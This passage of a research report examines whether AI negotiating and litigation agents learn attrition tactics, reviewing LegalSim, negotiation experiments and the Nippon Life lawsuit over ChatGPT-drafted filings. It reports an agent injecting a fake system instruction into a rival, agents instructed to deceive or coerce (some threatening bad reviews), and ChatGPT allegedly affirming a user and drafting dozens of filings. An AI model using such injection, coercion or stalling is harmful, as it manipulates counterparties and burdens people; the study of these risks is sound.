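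The rewards also discouraged stalling, since the agent in all three negotiation studies got nothing if there was no deal. The refund agent in the kettle example, by contrast, earned the full reward whenever a case closed without a payout. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to escape deadlock after round 20, but for the refund agent that deadlock would have been the best possible result, and training would have reinforced it.

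A direct test could reuse most of the April study's design. Researchers would train several copies of the same agent with the same reward for results, changing only how much each reply costs the counterparty. The agents' instructions would not mention delay, and the limit on rounds would have to be high enough to allow it. The counterparty would also have to take its costs into account. A language model might ignore an instruction saying that every reply costs $2, so the researchers would need to train it to maximize what it has left after costs, or program it to quit when continuing is no longer worthwhile.

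If agents learned to ask for more documents, reopen settled points or answer more slowly when the counterparty's replies were more expensive, that would be good evidence that they had discovered attrition. The researchers could then make the counterparty's replies free and measure how much of the agents' advantage disappeared. Rubinstein's model implies that they would need to compare the terms of the deals as well as the number of messages.

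*LegalSim* comes closer to these conditions, because its agents can impose costs on each other, but it also rewards them for doing so.

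## A simulated court in which agents were paid to burden each other

Badhe published LegalSim in the proceedings of a legal language processing workshop in November 2025. Each side in the simulated court has a budget, and the other side's filings can drain it. Because the trained agent was rewarded directly for burdening its opponent, the study can't show whether a reward for winning alone would lead to attrition. Some of its results also contradict each other.

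### How a case runs

A plaintiff and a defendant take turns. The simulation tracks each side's budget, fees, sanctions and "burden", a running total of procedural strain. It also scores the merits of each side's case.

On each turn a party picks one of 13 moves. It can request documents, object to a request, file a motion (a formal request to the judge) or respond to one. It can ask the judge to make the other side hand over documents, or to punish the other side. It can confer with the other side, offer to settle, try to move the case to another court, cite a legal authority or start a new proceeding such as bankruptcy. It can also withdraw or do nothing. The parties don't write arguments, and a motion is a label with a few numbers attached, such as a rating of how aggressive it is.

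A rules file sets what each move costs and which other moves it temporarily blocks. For example, if the defendant files for bankruptcy, neither side can file motions or request documents for 60 steps. In a version based on tax law, citing the right statute costs a party 2 units and suspends collection for 20 steps.

The judge is a set of probabilities. A permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while a strict judge has a grant rate of 0.35 and a sanction tendency of 0.70. The case ends when the parties settle, a budget runs out or the simulation reaches its step limit.

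Badhe compared four policies for choosing moves:

- Hand-written rules follow simple logic about costs and burdens, and never learn.
- GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, reads 13 numbers describing the case and proposes a move.
- A bandit, which is a simple learning program, picks a tactic from a list and asks GPT-4o for a move that fits. It usually picks the tactic that has worked best in similar situations, but 10% of the time it picks at random.
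- A small neural network learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

GPT-4o's instructions describe it as an adversarial litigation strategy assistant and include sample moves marked as good. One of these is filing for bankruptcy, labeled with the tactic "delay", so GPT-4o could have been copying the example whenever it used delaying tactics. The PPO agent had no such hints and its network had not been trained on any text about lawsuits, so it could only have learned to burden opponents from its reward and its practice games.

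### What the PPO agent earned

At each step, the agent received

reward = 0.20 × rise in opponent's burden − 0.01 × rise in own cost − 0.01 × rise in own burden.

Badhe describes a final bonus of 5 if the plaintiff won and a final penalty of 5 if the defendant won. This makes sense for an agent playing the plaintiff, but the signs would have to be reversed for an agent playing the defendant.

Adding one unit of burden to the opponent earned an agent as much as cutting its own costs by 20 units. Leaving aside its own costs and burden, an agent that won after adding 10 units of burden would earn 5 + 2 = 7, the same as one that lost after adding 60 units (−5 + 12 = 7). The 50 extra units of burden made up for losing the case.

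Training also discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a win 60 steps away was worth only about 2.7, while the reward for imposing a burden right away counted in full.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward without changing which policy is best if the reward equals the change in a score assigned to each situation. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the score must be zero when the episode ends, or the remainder can change the best policy. LegalSim's payment for burden depends on the change in a running total, but the agent keeps everything it has earned for burdening its opponent, so the payment can change which policy is best.

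Badhe could have cancelled these rewards by subtracting 0.20 for each unit of burden at the end. The losing agent in the example would then finish with −5 instead of 7. But the rewards along the way would still have steered the agent towards burdening its opponent early in training, so it wouldn't have discovered the tactic unaided. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, avoided turn-by-turn rewards because they build in a strategy that the agent is supposed to learn.

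### A score for procedural pressure

Badhe measured how hard each side pressed the other with an "exploit score", which was also the reward for training the bandit:

score = 0.35 × cost inflation + 0.25 × calendar pressure + 0.25 × settlement pressure + 0.15 × rule compliance

For each side, cost inflation is the opponent's fees divided by its own. Calendar pressure is the opponent's burden divided by 1 plus its own burden. Settlement pressure is the number of settlement offers multiplied by 1 minus the merits of its own case, up to a cap. Rule compliance lowers the score of a side that incurs sanctions.

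Suppose a plaintiff with merits of 0.4 spends $10,000 and has a burden of 2, while the defendant spends $20,000 and has a burden of 6. The plaintiff makes one settlement offer and incurs no sanctions, which for simplicity counts as 0.

- Cost inflation is 20,000 / 10,000 = 2, which adds 0.70.
- Calendar pressure is 6 / (1 + 2) = 2, which adds 0.50.
- Settlement pressure is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6, which adds 0.15.

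The score is 1.35. If the plaintiff files the same papers using cheap software and spends only $200, cost inflation rises to 100 and contributes 35 points. The score then rises to 35.65, although the defendant is no worse off.

The score can also rank harms in the wrong order. A party that spends $50,000 to make its opponent spend $100,000 gets 0.70 for cost inflation, while a party that spends $100 to make its opponent spend $5,000 gets 17.50, even though the first opponent lost 20 times as much. Cost inflation resembles the cost ratio in the kettle dispute. A high ratio means that pressure is cheap to apply, but it doesn't measure how much was applied.

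Badhe flagged any case with a score of at least 0.6, which even a balanced dispute can reach. If both sides have equal fees and each has a burden of 9, each gets 0.35 for fees and 0.225 for burden. A single settlement offer from a side with merits of 0.5 adds 0.125, for a total of 0.70.

### Asking for documents again and again

Badhe gives an example of an "exploit chain". The plaintiff confers with the defendant, asks for documents from ten people and offers to settle for 100,000. It then makes two more requests, one covering twelve people and the other eight. The defendant asks the judge for protection and files two responses. Each request stays below the level that the simulated rules treat as excessive.

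The defendant has more reason to accept the settlement offer if it expects another expensive request, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's nuisance suits. The example doesn't include the merits of the case or the cost of each reply. The plaintiff could be looking for evidence it needs, in which case the requests would benefit it even if the defendant could answer them for free.

It is also unclear how much of this sequence any agent invented. One of GPT-4o's prompts includes a suggested request covering ten people, and the plaintiff's first request also covered ten. If GPT-4o chose that move, it may have taken the number from the prompt.

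### The heaviest pressure went with the fewest wins

The policies played each other in both roles and under both judges. The win rates below count a settlement as half a win.

| Policy | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | −97.6 |
| Bandit with GPT-4o | 57.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 15.8 | 5.5 | 95.9 |
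| Hand-written rules | 25.4% | 40.0 | 8.3 | −97.9 |

Averaged over both roles, the hand-written rules won least often with an exploit score of about 24, while the PPO agent won most often with a score of about 1. This seems to be evidence against the idea that procedural pressure wins cases.

However, the PPO agent may have applied heavy pressure while incurring high costs itself, which would leave its score low. Its reward encouraged this, since it subtracted only 0.01 for each unit of the agent's own costs. The results tables don't list the total burden each policy imposed, so they can't show whether the agent did what Badhe rewarded it for doing.

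The bandit's result is also odd, because it learned from the exploit score itself yet finished with the lowest average of the four. GPT-4o without the bandit scored about ten times as high. Perhaps the bandit had too little training to learn which tactics raised the score.

### Results that contradict each other

Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lowered exploit scores, but the test results don't show this. The average score was 24.6 at a sanction tendency of 0.10, 24.2 at 0.50 and 25.7 at 0.90. The strictest setting had the highest average, although the differences are tiny compared with the margins of error of about 8 points either way.

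The comparison between the two judges doesn't support the claim either. Under the strict judge, scores fell for GPT-4o and the bandit but rose for the hand-written rules and the PPO agent. None of these changes was large compared with the random variation between cases.

The sanctions test supposedly averaged all four policies, but their scores in the main results average only about 9. The test's scores of 24 to 26 match the hand-written rules alone. If the test covered only those rules, the flat result is unsurprising, because they can't learn to avoid sanctions. The PPO agent had also stopped learning by then. To test whether sanctions deter a learning agent, Badhe would have needed to train a new one at each sanction level.

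The ratings are another problem. Badhe used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two players' ratings determines how likely each is to beat the other. The PPO agent won most often and the hand-written rules won least often, yet their ratings are nearly equal. Badhe says the ratings also reflect how closely policies play their opponents. But the standard model uses only wins and losses, and when everyone plays everyone equally often, it ranks players by their total wins. The ratings and the win rates therefore can't both come from a standard fit to the same results.

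Badhe's description of the individual pairings doesn't match the win rates either. The rates are consistent with each policy playing 120 games, 40 against each of the other three. The bandit reportedly won at least 56% of its games against every opponent, and GPT-4o was clearly ahead of the PPO agent. The PPO agent could then have won at most 44% of its games against the bandit and less than half against GPT-4o. Even if it beat the hand-written rules every time, its overall win rate would be below 65%, but the reported rate is 74%.

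A similar conflict affects the main finding about pressure. When Badhe compares exploit scores within each pairing, the hand-written rules are under the most pressure, but in the table above they apply the most. These results can't both be true of the same games. If the pairings are right, the policy under the most pressure also lost most often, which would suggest that applying pressure does help.

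Badhe also describes the PPO agent as trained in self-play, but the experimental details show that it trained on 300 cases against the hand-written rules, which it faced again in the evaluation. Like the repetitive negotiator of 2017, it may have learned what works only on its training partner, a risk that *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns about. The PPO agent's record fits this warning if it had an advantage only over the hand-written rules, as Badhe reports in describing the pairings.

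Badhe acknowledges that the simulated rules are coarse, that the judges never adapt and that the weights in the exploit score are design choices. The training was modest, and Badhe did not compare the results with real cases. Badhe cautions against assuming that the results apply to actual courts.

### Paying only for the outcome

LegalSim could still help answer the main question, because researchers can change its costs by editing rule files, without rewriting the program. They could use it for the same test as the haggling buyer that Liu and colleagues trained, changing only what each reply costs the opponent and then setting that cost to zero. Training on outcomes alone is practical in many settings, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes six kinds of negotiation in which the reward comes only at the end.

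A rerun would need these changes:

1. The agent's reward would be the money it receives or pays at the end, minus its own legal costs. The opponent's costs and burden would not appear in it. Using money also distinguishes between settlements. A plaintiff who gets $180 for a claim worth $10 has gained $170 beyond the merits, but LegalSim would count any settlement as half a win.
2. One court would make responses free for the agent's opponent, and others might charge half, double or five times the usual amount.
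3. Researchers would train the agent against several kinds of cost-conscious opponent and keep others back for testing.

The PPO agent would suit this test well, because it was not trained on text about stalling. Researchers who used a language model instead would have to remove the tactic labels and the example of filing for bankruptcy to cause delay.

The reward should not penalise long cases. Tabacof and Joglekar deducted up to 0.05 for dragging out a negotiation, which is sensible for a sales agent but would discourage the behaviour under study. Discounting can distort the result the other way, by rewarding delay. With Badhe's discount of 1% per step, a defendant who owes $100 would treat a payment 60 steps away as a loss of only about $55. The defendant would gain by delaying even if the plaintiff didn't mind waiting, much like the firm that earns interest on a customer's refund.

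The test would also need far more games than Badhe ran. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55%, researchers would need nearly 1,600 games in each of the two courts. They would have to repeat the training too, because two agents trained in the same way can turn out differently.

A related legal experiment shows how a small sample can mislead. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained models to write legal arguments with and without a live adversary. On 18 cases, the model trained with an adversary seemed to hold up about 29% better under attack. On 29 cases, the advantage disappeared, and the models tied on 28. Kim recommends at least five training runs and a main measure chosen in advance. For the LegalSim rerun, that measure could be the money an agent gains beyond what its case merits.

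In LegalSim, the merits of a case are only numbers set by the simulation, but researchers could later use real disputes. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil trials and compared the results with the real judgments. They could change one feature of a trial, such as how strongly the defendant argued, while keeping the case materials the same. Their simulation doesn't include the parties' costs, so researchers would have to add them.

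If the agents didn't learn attrition, the reason might be poor training. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a model, the improvement in one of their smaller models rose from 0.023 to 0.089 on their scale. To check for this problem, researchers could train another agent with the same settings but use Badhe's original reward, which rewards the agent for burdening its opponent. If that agent didn't learn to do so either, researchers could conclude little from the others' failure about whether a reward for winning leads to attrition.

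## How off-the-shelf language models behave in negotiations

An off-the-shelf model is a language model used as released, without further training for the task. Training can reinforce stalling only if the agent already stalls sometimes, so it matters whether off-the-shelf models do. Most of the evidence comes from negotiations between two models, neither of which gets tired.

### A competition between negotiating agents

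*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition held in early 2025, in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the main round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental agreement. In both rounds, each agent faced every other agent, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

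The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created for both sides, the impression they left and how few messages they needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the others.

The researchers also had a stronger model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals. Agents with dominant instructions had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. When dominant agents did reach a deal, they claimed more of the value. Warm agents still did better overall because they reached deals more often, even though they earned fewer points per deal in the contract negotiations.

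This doesn't show that long conversations cause impasses. Negotiations end when the two sides agree, but stuck ones continue until somebody gives up. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of producing a deal and both sides give up after 12 messages without one. About 28% of negotiations would fail. These would all last 12 messages, while the successful ones would average about five, even though length didn't cause the failures.

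Results also varied with the subject of the negotiation. Rental talks averaged 20 messages and produced a deal 63% of the time, compared with 7 messages and 75% for the table. A rental agreement has more terms to settle, which could explain both differences. Every agent faced every other, so lucky pairings can't explain the results. But warmth was not assigned at random, and people who write warm instructions may also write better ones.

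The competition is weak evidence about attrition. A long conversation lowered both agents' scores for brevity, but it didn't wear either of them down. The agents could also leave. In the price negotiations, each knew of a shop that would buy or sell the same item at a stated price. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in the article that people are wrong to think they can be ruthless with a bot because it will be "endlessly patient".

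In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. The customer with the faulty kettle is in this position, since nobody else will pay the refund.

One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on sending its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list their offers from opening to final. This is deception rather than attrition, because it would have worked just as well if replying took no time or resources.

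### Pressing for a meeting time

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. One agent earned a full point for the time it wanted most, half a point for a time it could accept, and nothing if the time was bad for its user or the two agents failed to agree. In different versions of the experiment, the researchers told this agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the other. For coercion, they also gave it tools to penalize the other agent for refusing, and some agents threatened to file a negative review of the other agent's collaboration.

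The researchers aimed to run each version 100 times with each of 18 pairs of models. When they told the agent to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time.

| Instruction | Got the preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The coercion runs ended after at most 8 turns, and the others after at most 12. With four more turns, some of the failed negotiations might have produced a meeting, so 44.7% is an upper bound.

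Coercion won the preferred slot much more often than fair negotiation did, but it gained agents little overall. Even if every remaining coercion run had ended in a compromise, the coercing agents would have averaged only about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for an agent that always settled for an acceptable slot. Coercion significantly raised the agent's score in 9 of the 18 pairs and lowered it in 7.

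Most of the breakdowns happened when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. It tended to offer a compromise, while the agent pressing it tended to hold out for more. Breakdowns were also common under persuasion, so threats can't fully explain them.

Models also differed in their willingness to threaten. Across the whole study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each took part in more than 2,200 coercion runs. Opus made threats in 17 of its runs and Sonnet in 4, all while scheduling a meeting. The 53.5% success rate covers every model that received the instruction, including these two, so it doesn't measure how well threats work.

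A threatened bad review is not an attrition tactic under the working test, because the harm goes beyond the burden of replying. The agents were also following an instruction to coerce. The experiment still helps us understand holding out, which is risky for an agent that needs a deal, though the firm in the kettle dispute would have counted the 44.7% as wins.

### How much delay is too much

Counting rounds isn't enough to tell whether a negotiation took too long, because each side may learn something it needs to know from the other's offers and refusals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) therefore compares language models with a theoretical benchmark in which both sides are fully rational and draw the right conclusions from each other's moves.

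In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. At these prices, the most profitable order equals average demand. Each side's profit shrinks with every round, and both sides know by how much.

In the benchmark:

1. If the buyer makes the opening offer, the offer reveals the level of demand and the seller accepts. This takes one round.
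2. If the seller makes the opening offer and demand is high, the buyer accepts. This also takes one round.
3. If the seller makes the opening offer and demand is low, the buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts. This takes two rounds, and the refusal is useful because it shows that demand is low.

The average across these cases is 1.25 rounds. Rational players would have no need for any more.

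Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining with a copy of itself. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit before any deduction for delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average.

To see what the extra rounds cost, take the negotiations in which each side kept 90% of its profit from one round to the next. These lasted 3.39 rounds on average, 2.14 more than the benchmark, so the loss was

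1 − 0.9^2.14 ≈ 20%.

Across all levels of patience in the main experiment, counting delay reduced captured profit from 95.4% to 66.2% of the maximum. The reduction ranged from 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, because a round between two programs takes seconds and few companies lose 10% of a contract's value in that time.

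Some of the extra rounds improved the contracts. The strongest model from each company took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the possible profit, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. The deduction for delay offset this gain, leaving the strongest models at 65.3% and the weakest at 65.4%.

Poor opening offers may explain part of the delay, but they can't explain all of it. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two levels of demand and therefore wrong for both. A rational seller would have made an offer that suited one kind of buyer and led the other to refuse. Buyers who went first proposed close to the right quantity, but their negotiations lasted just as long, probably because the two sides spent the remaining rounds haggling over the payment.

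### When waiting costs one side more

Liang and Xu also varied how much each side lost by waiting, which makes their study the most relevant of these to attrition. When the buyer kept 90% of its profit each round and the seller kept 40%, the buyer ended up with 70.9% of the joint profit. When the researchers swapped these figures, the buyer got 40.2%. In the benchmark for rational players, the buyer would have gotten about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. The models therefore took advantage of an impatient counterparty, but much less than rational players would have.

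At least part of this gain passes the working test for attrition because it comes from the other side's cost of waiting. Nobody told the models to stall, but the prompts included both sides' patience and the formula for calculating profit, so the models didn't have to find the other side's weakness themselves.

The models didn't exploit the other side's impatience by dragging out the talks, either. Negotiations with one very impatient side took 2.6 to 2.8 rounds, compared with 3.39 when both sides were patient. When the researchers removed the penalty for waiting, negotiations lengthened to 4.02 rounds. As in Rubinstein's model, the patient side seems to have gotten better terms because of the prospect of waiting, without the talks taking longer.

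A company can also choose how patient its agent appears. Liang and Xu calculated what would happen if a seller actually kept 70% of its profit each round but the prompts for both agents put the figure at 90%. Seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers with the exaggerated figure. This fits Myatt's finding that players in a war of attrition have a reason to seem strong, although here the buyer's agent had no reason to doubt the number. Exaggeration helped buyers less consistently, and some buyer models did better when the prompts made them seem less patient than they were.

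An earlier experiment found that small models made little use of bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate with copies of themselves over the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied the alternatives and time pressure that the prompts gave one or both sides.

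None of the four models got a higher price when selling from a strong position than from a weak one, although a strong position should raise the price. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 in both cases when the prompt included details of the house, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000. The experiment changed alternatives and time pressure together, so it can't show the effect of time pressure alone. These results may differ from Liang and Xu's because Liang and Xu included stronger models, or because they gave the models an exact figure for the cost of each round.

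### Knowing what the other side wants

To use attrition deliberately, an agent has to notice a weakness and then exploit it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models could notice a weakness without exploiting it. They had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly chosen priorities, and in some negotiations the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

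Sellers got worse deals on average when only they were told the other side's priorities, even though this information should have helped them. The researchers scored deals for each side from 0, where it would be just as happy to walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome. The seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%.

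The written reasoning of the model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to give buyers what the buyers wanted without asking for enough in return. For example, when a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than the two sides' priorities did.

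The researchers required each agent to write down what it would give and ask for before every offer. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. When both sides had the extra information, failures rose from 13% to 20%. The researchers also repeated their experiments with another 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that an agent can profit from knowing that a buyer is in a hurry, even if it can't profit from knowing the buyer's favourite warranty, at least when the prompt states the cost of waiting as a number. This may be because acting on one number is easier than trading off ten terms. Cosentino and colleagues didn't vary the cost of waiting, so their study can't settle this.

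### Strategy or incompetence

A model that prolongs a negotiation as a strategy should get a better deal by doing so. The best example is GPT-5.2, the strongest OpenAI model in the supply-chain study. The weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the joint profit when it bought from GPT-5.2, compared with 41.9% when it bought from a copy of itself. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's success as a seller to holding out longer. Its negotiations with GPT-5-mini took 2.46 rounds when it was selling and 2.03 when it was buying. But swapping the roles changed the buyer as well as the seller, and GPT-5.2 may also have made better offers. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping GPT-5.2's offers the same and changing only how long it holds out.

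Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, took longer than any other model when bargaining with itself, at 3.75 rounds. Yet it was the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27.3% of the profit. It tended to respond with offers slightly above its costs instead of pressing for more.

Negotiations also took fewer rounds when the researchers let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, and the division of profit didn't change significantly. This suggests that many of the extra rounds had served no strategic purpose, although both sides were GPT-5.2, so any advantages they gained from holding out might have cancelled each other.

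The overall pattern looks more like incompetence than strategy. If the models had been using delay to wear down impatient counterparties, they should have taken longer when the other side had more to lose, and they didn't. The scheduling experiment showed a different risk, that models told to press for an outcome can hold out stubbornly even when a compromise would serve them better.

An agent that reopens a settled clause because it has lost track of the conversation takes up as much of a person's time as one that does it on purpose. If the person gets tired and gives up, and the agent gets a better result, training on results will reinforce the mistake. An off-the-shelf model's confusion could in this way develop into a learned tactic.

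### The missing experiments with people

None of these experiments had an AI agent, which doesn't tire, negotiate with a person who has other demands on their time. The people in Shah and colleagues' comparison had negotiated with each other. Liang and Xu mention a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people bargained with language models acting as suppliers, but they don't describe it as a test of waiting or fatigue. There seems to be no published experiment from 2026 that varies how much a person loses by continuing to negotiate with an AI agent.

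The agents in the MIT competition are a poor substitute for people. They could abandon a ruthless opponent and start the next negotiation with no memory of the last one. A person who has already spent an hour on a refund may be tired, angry or determined to get something for the effort. An experiment with people would have to give them a reason to value their time, for example by letting them leave early for other paid work. Participants who receive a flat fee for a two-hour session have little reason to mind if the agent asks for the receipt again.

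## What has been seen in courts, public bodies and companies

Outside the laboratory, people already deal with court filings written by chatbots, refusals based on software, and voice agents built to waste their time. Nobody controlled the conditions in these cases, and none shows an agent learning attrition tactics from being trained only to win. Unlike the experiments, though, they involve people who get tired and companies with real legal bills.

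### A settled case that came back

In 2019, Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Her employer's insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, paid until November 2021, then decided that she no longer counted as disabled under the policy. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims related to the policy in return for a payment. The court closed the case for good.

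A year later Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she couldn't. Most of what is known about what happened next comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in March against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the complaint, Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and began to represent herself, using ChatGPT to draft her filings.

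The complaint counts them in two groups:

- In the old case, she filed a motion to reopen it, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements.
- In a new case, which she began against two other companies and then extended to the insurer, she filed 44 motions, demands and similar documents. She also made 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, one of which appears among the 44 as well.

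That makes 88 documents, not counting the complaints that started and expanded the new case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the total only as "over 60".

Dela Torre asked the judge to reopen the old case, and the judge refused 22 days later. In that time the docket, which lists filings by both sides and the court, grew from entry 37 to entry 94. Her subpoena gave the insurer five days to hand over surveillance records in a case that had been closed for a year. When the insurer's lawyer got extra time because of an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries. Another filing cited a court decision that doesn't exist.

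Nippon Life puts its legal costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per document. If Dela Torre paid $20 a month for ChatGPT for 14 months, plus the $405 fee for a new federal case, she would have spent $685, and Nippon Life's costs would be about 440 times hers. But she also spent time on the filings. If that came to 500 hours, valued at $15 an hour, her total cost would be about $8,200, and Nippon Life's would be only about 37 times as high.

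The insurer's complaint says her filings were "calculated to force NIPPON to expend resources" and attributes them to anger. The judge in the first case gave a milder explanation, that she had second thoughts about settling. Both could be true, and she may well have believed in all 88 documents she filed.

Dela Torre doesn't seem to have won anything. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports that the insurer successfully defended itself in both cases, although the insurer's complaint, from three weeks earlier, treats the second as still in progress. In the nuisance-suit model, a defendant facing a $300,000 bill would have paid almost that much to end the dispute. The insurer may have refused because its many other former claimants might try the same thing if it paid. The filings were expensive for the insurer, but they failed as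 an attrition tactic unless Dela Torre's aim was to make it suffer.

### Who is responsible for the filings

The insurer did not sue Dela Torre over the costs. It sued OpenAI, on three grounds:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing her to break the settlement.
- OpenAI aided an abuse of process, meaning the use of court procedures for a purpose they weren't designed for.
- OpenAI practised law without a licence.

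It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. In OpenAI's view, an insurer's frustration at having to defend a lawsuit doesn't make the maker of the drafting tool liable. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT only predicts likely text, so it can't have the knowledge required for a claim of interfering with a contract (Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026)).

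The insurer replied that it was suing OpenAI rather than ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It also cited legal scholars who see signs of intent in an AI agent's persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing it as a text predictor. He also points out a weakness in the insurer's case, which relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than a later one, from 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

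OpenAI's argument that courts can control their own cases is partly right. The judge rejected the motion to reopen in 22 days. But a judge can act on a document only after it arrives, and by then the other side has usually paid a lawyer to read it.

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, so that it encouraged Dela Torre to continue litigating. The complaint doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. But if the claim were true, it would suggest how an AI system could produce attrition without anyone wanting or instructing it to. ChatGPT would have been rewarded for agreeing with an angry user and helping with the next motion, not for burdening the insurer or winning lawsuits, and the insurer's costs would have been a side effect.

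### How many lawsuits involve AI

Stanford University researchers estimate that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted writing, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). In Santa Clara, the figure was close to zero in 2022.

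Software that detects AI writing works poorly on legal documents, which use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

The researchers therefore needed documents whose origin they could be sure of. They started with legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges criticised someone for citing decisions that don't exist, because those filings almost certainly involved AI. For comparison, they used filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated how many of the new complaints looked more like the first group than the second.

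A simplified example shows why this calibration matters. Suppose a detector flags 60% of filings known to involve AI and 2% of those from before ChatGPT. This year it flags 22.3% of complaints. If p is the true share written with AI, then

0.60 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p) = 0.223, so p = 0.35.

The detector's raw figure would have been too low by more than a third. A detector that often flagged human writing could give a raw figure that was far too high.

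The method may still produce too low an estimate, because people who submit invented citations are probably the least careful users of AI, and someone who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft may leave fewer traces. Stanford HAI describes the estimate as conservative. Signs of AI drafting also don't show whether a claim is good or whether the person would have sued without a chatbot.

### Why the cause of the growth is hard to prove

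Federal courts have better records of who is suing. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases, focusing on self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer.

| Self-represented cases | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of all civil cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
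| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |

The total number of early docket entries per court rose by 158%, while entries per case rose by only 38%. The number of cases must therefore have grown by a factor of about 2.58 / 1.38 = 1.9. Most of the extra load came from more people suing, with less from each person filing more, and Dela Torre's 88 documents are far from typical.

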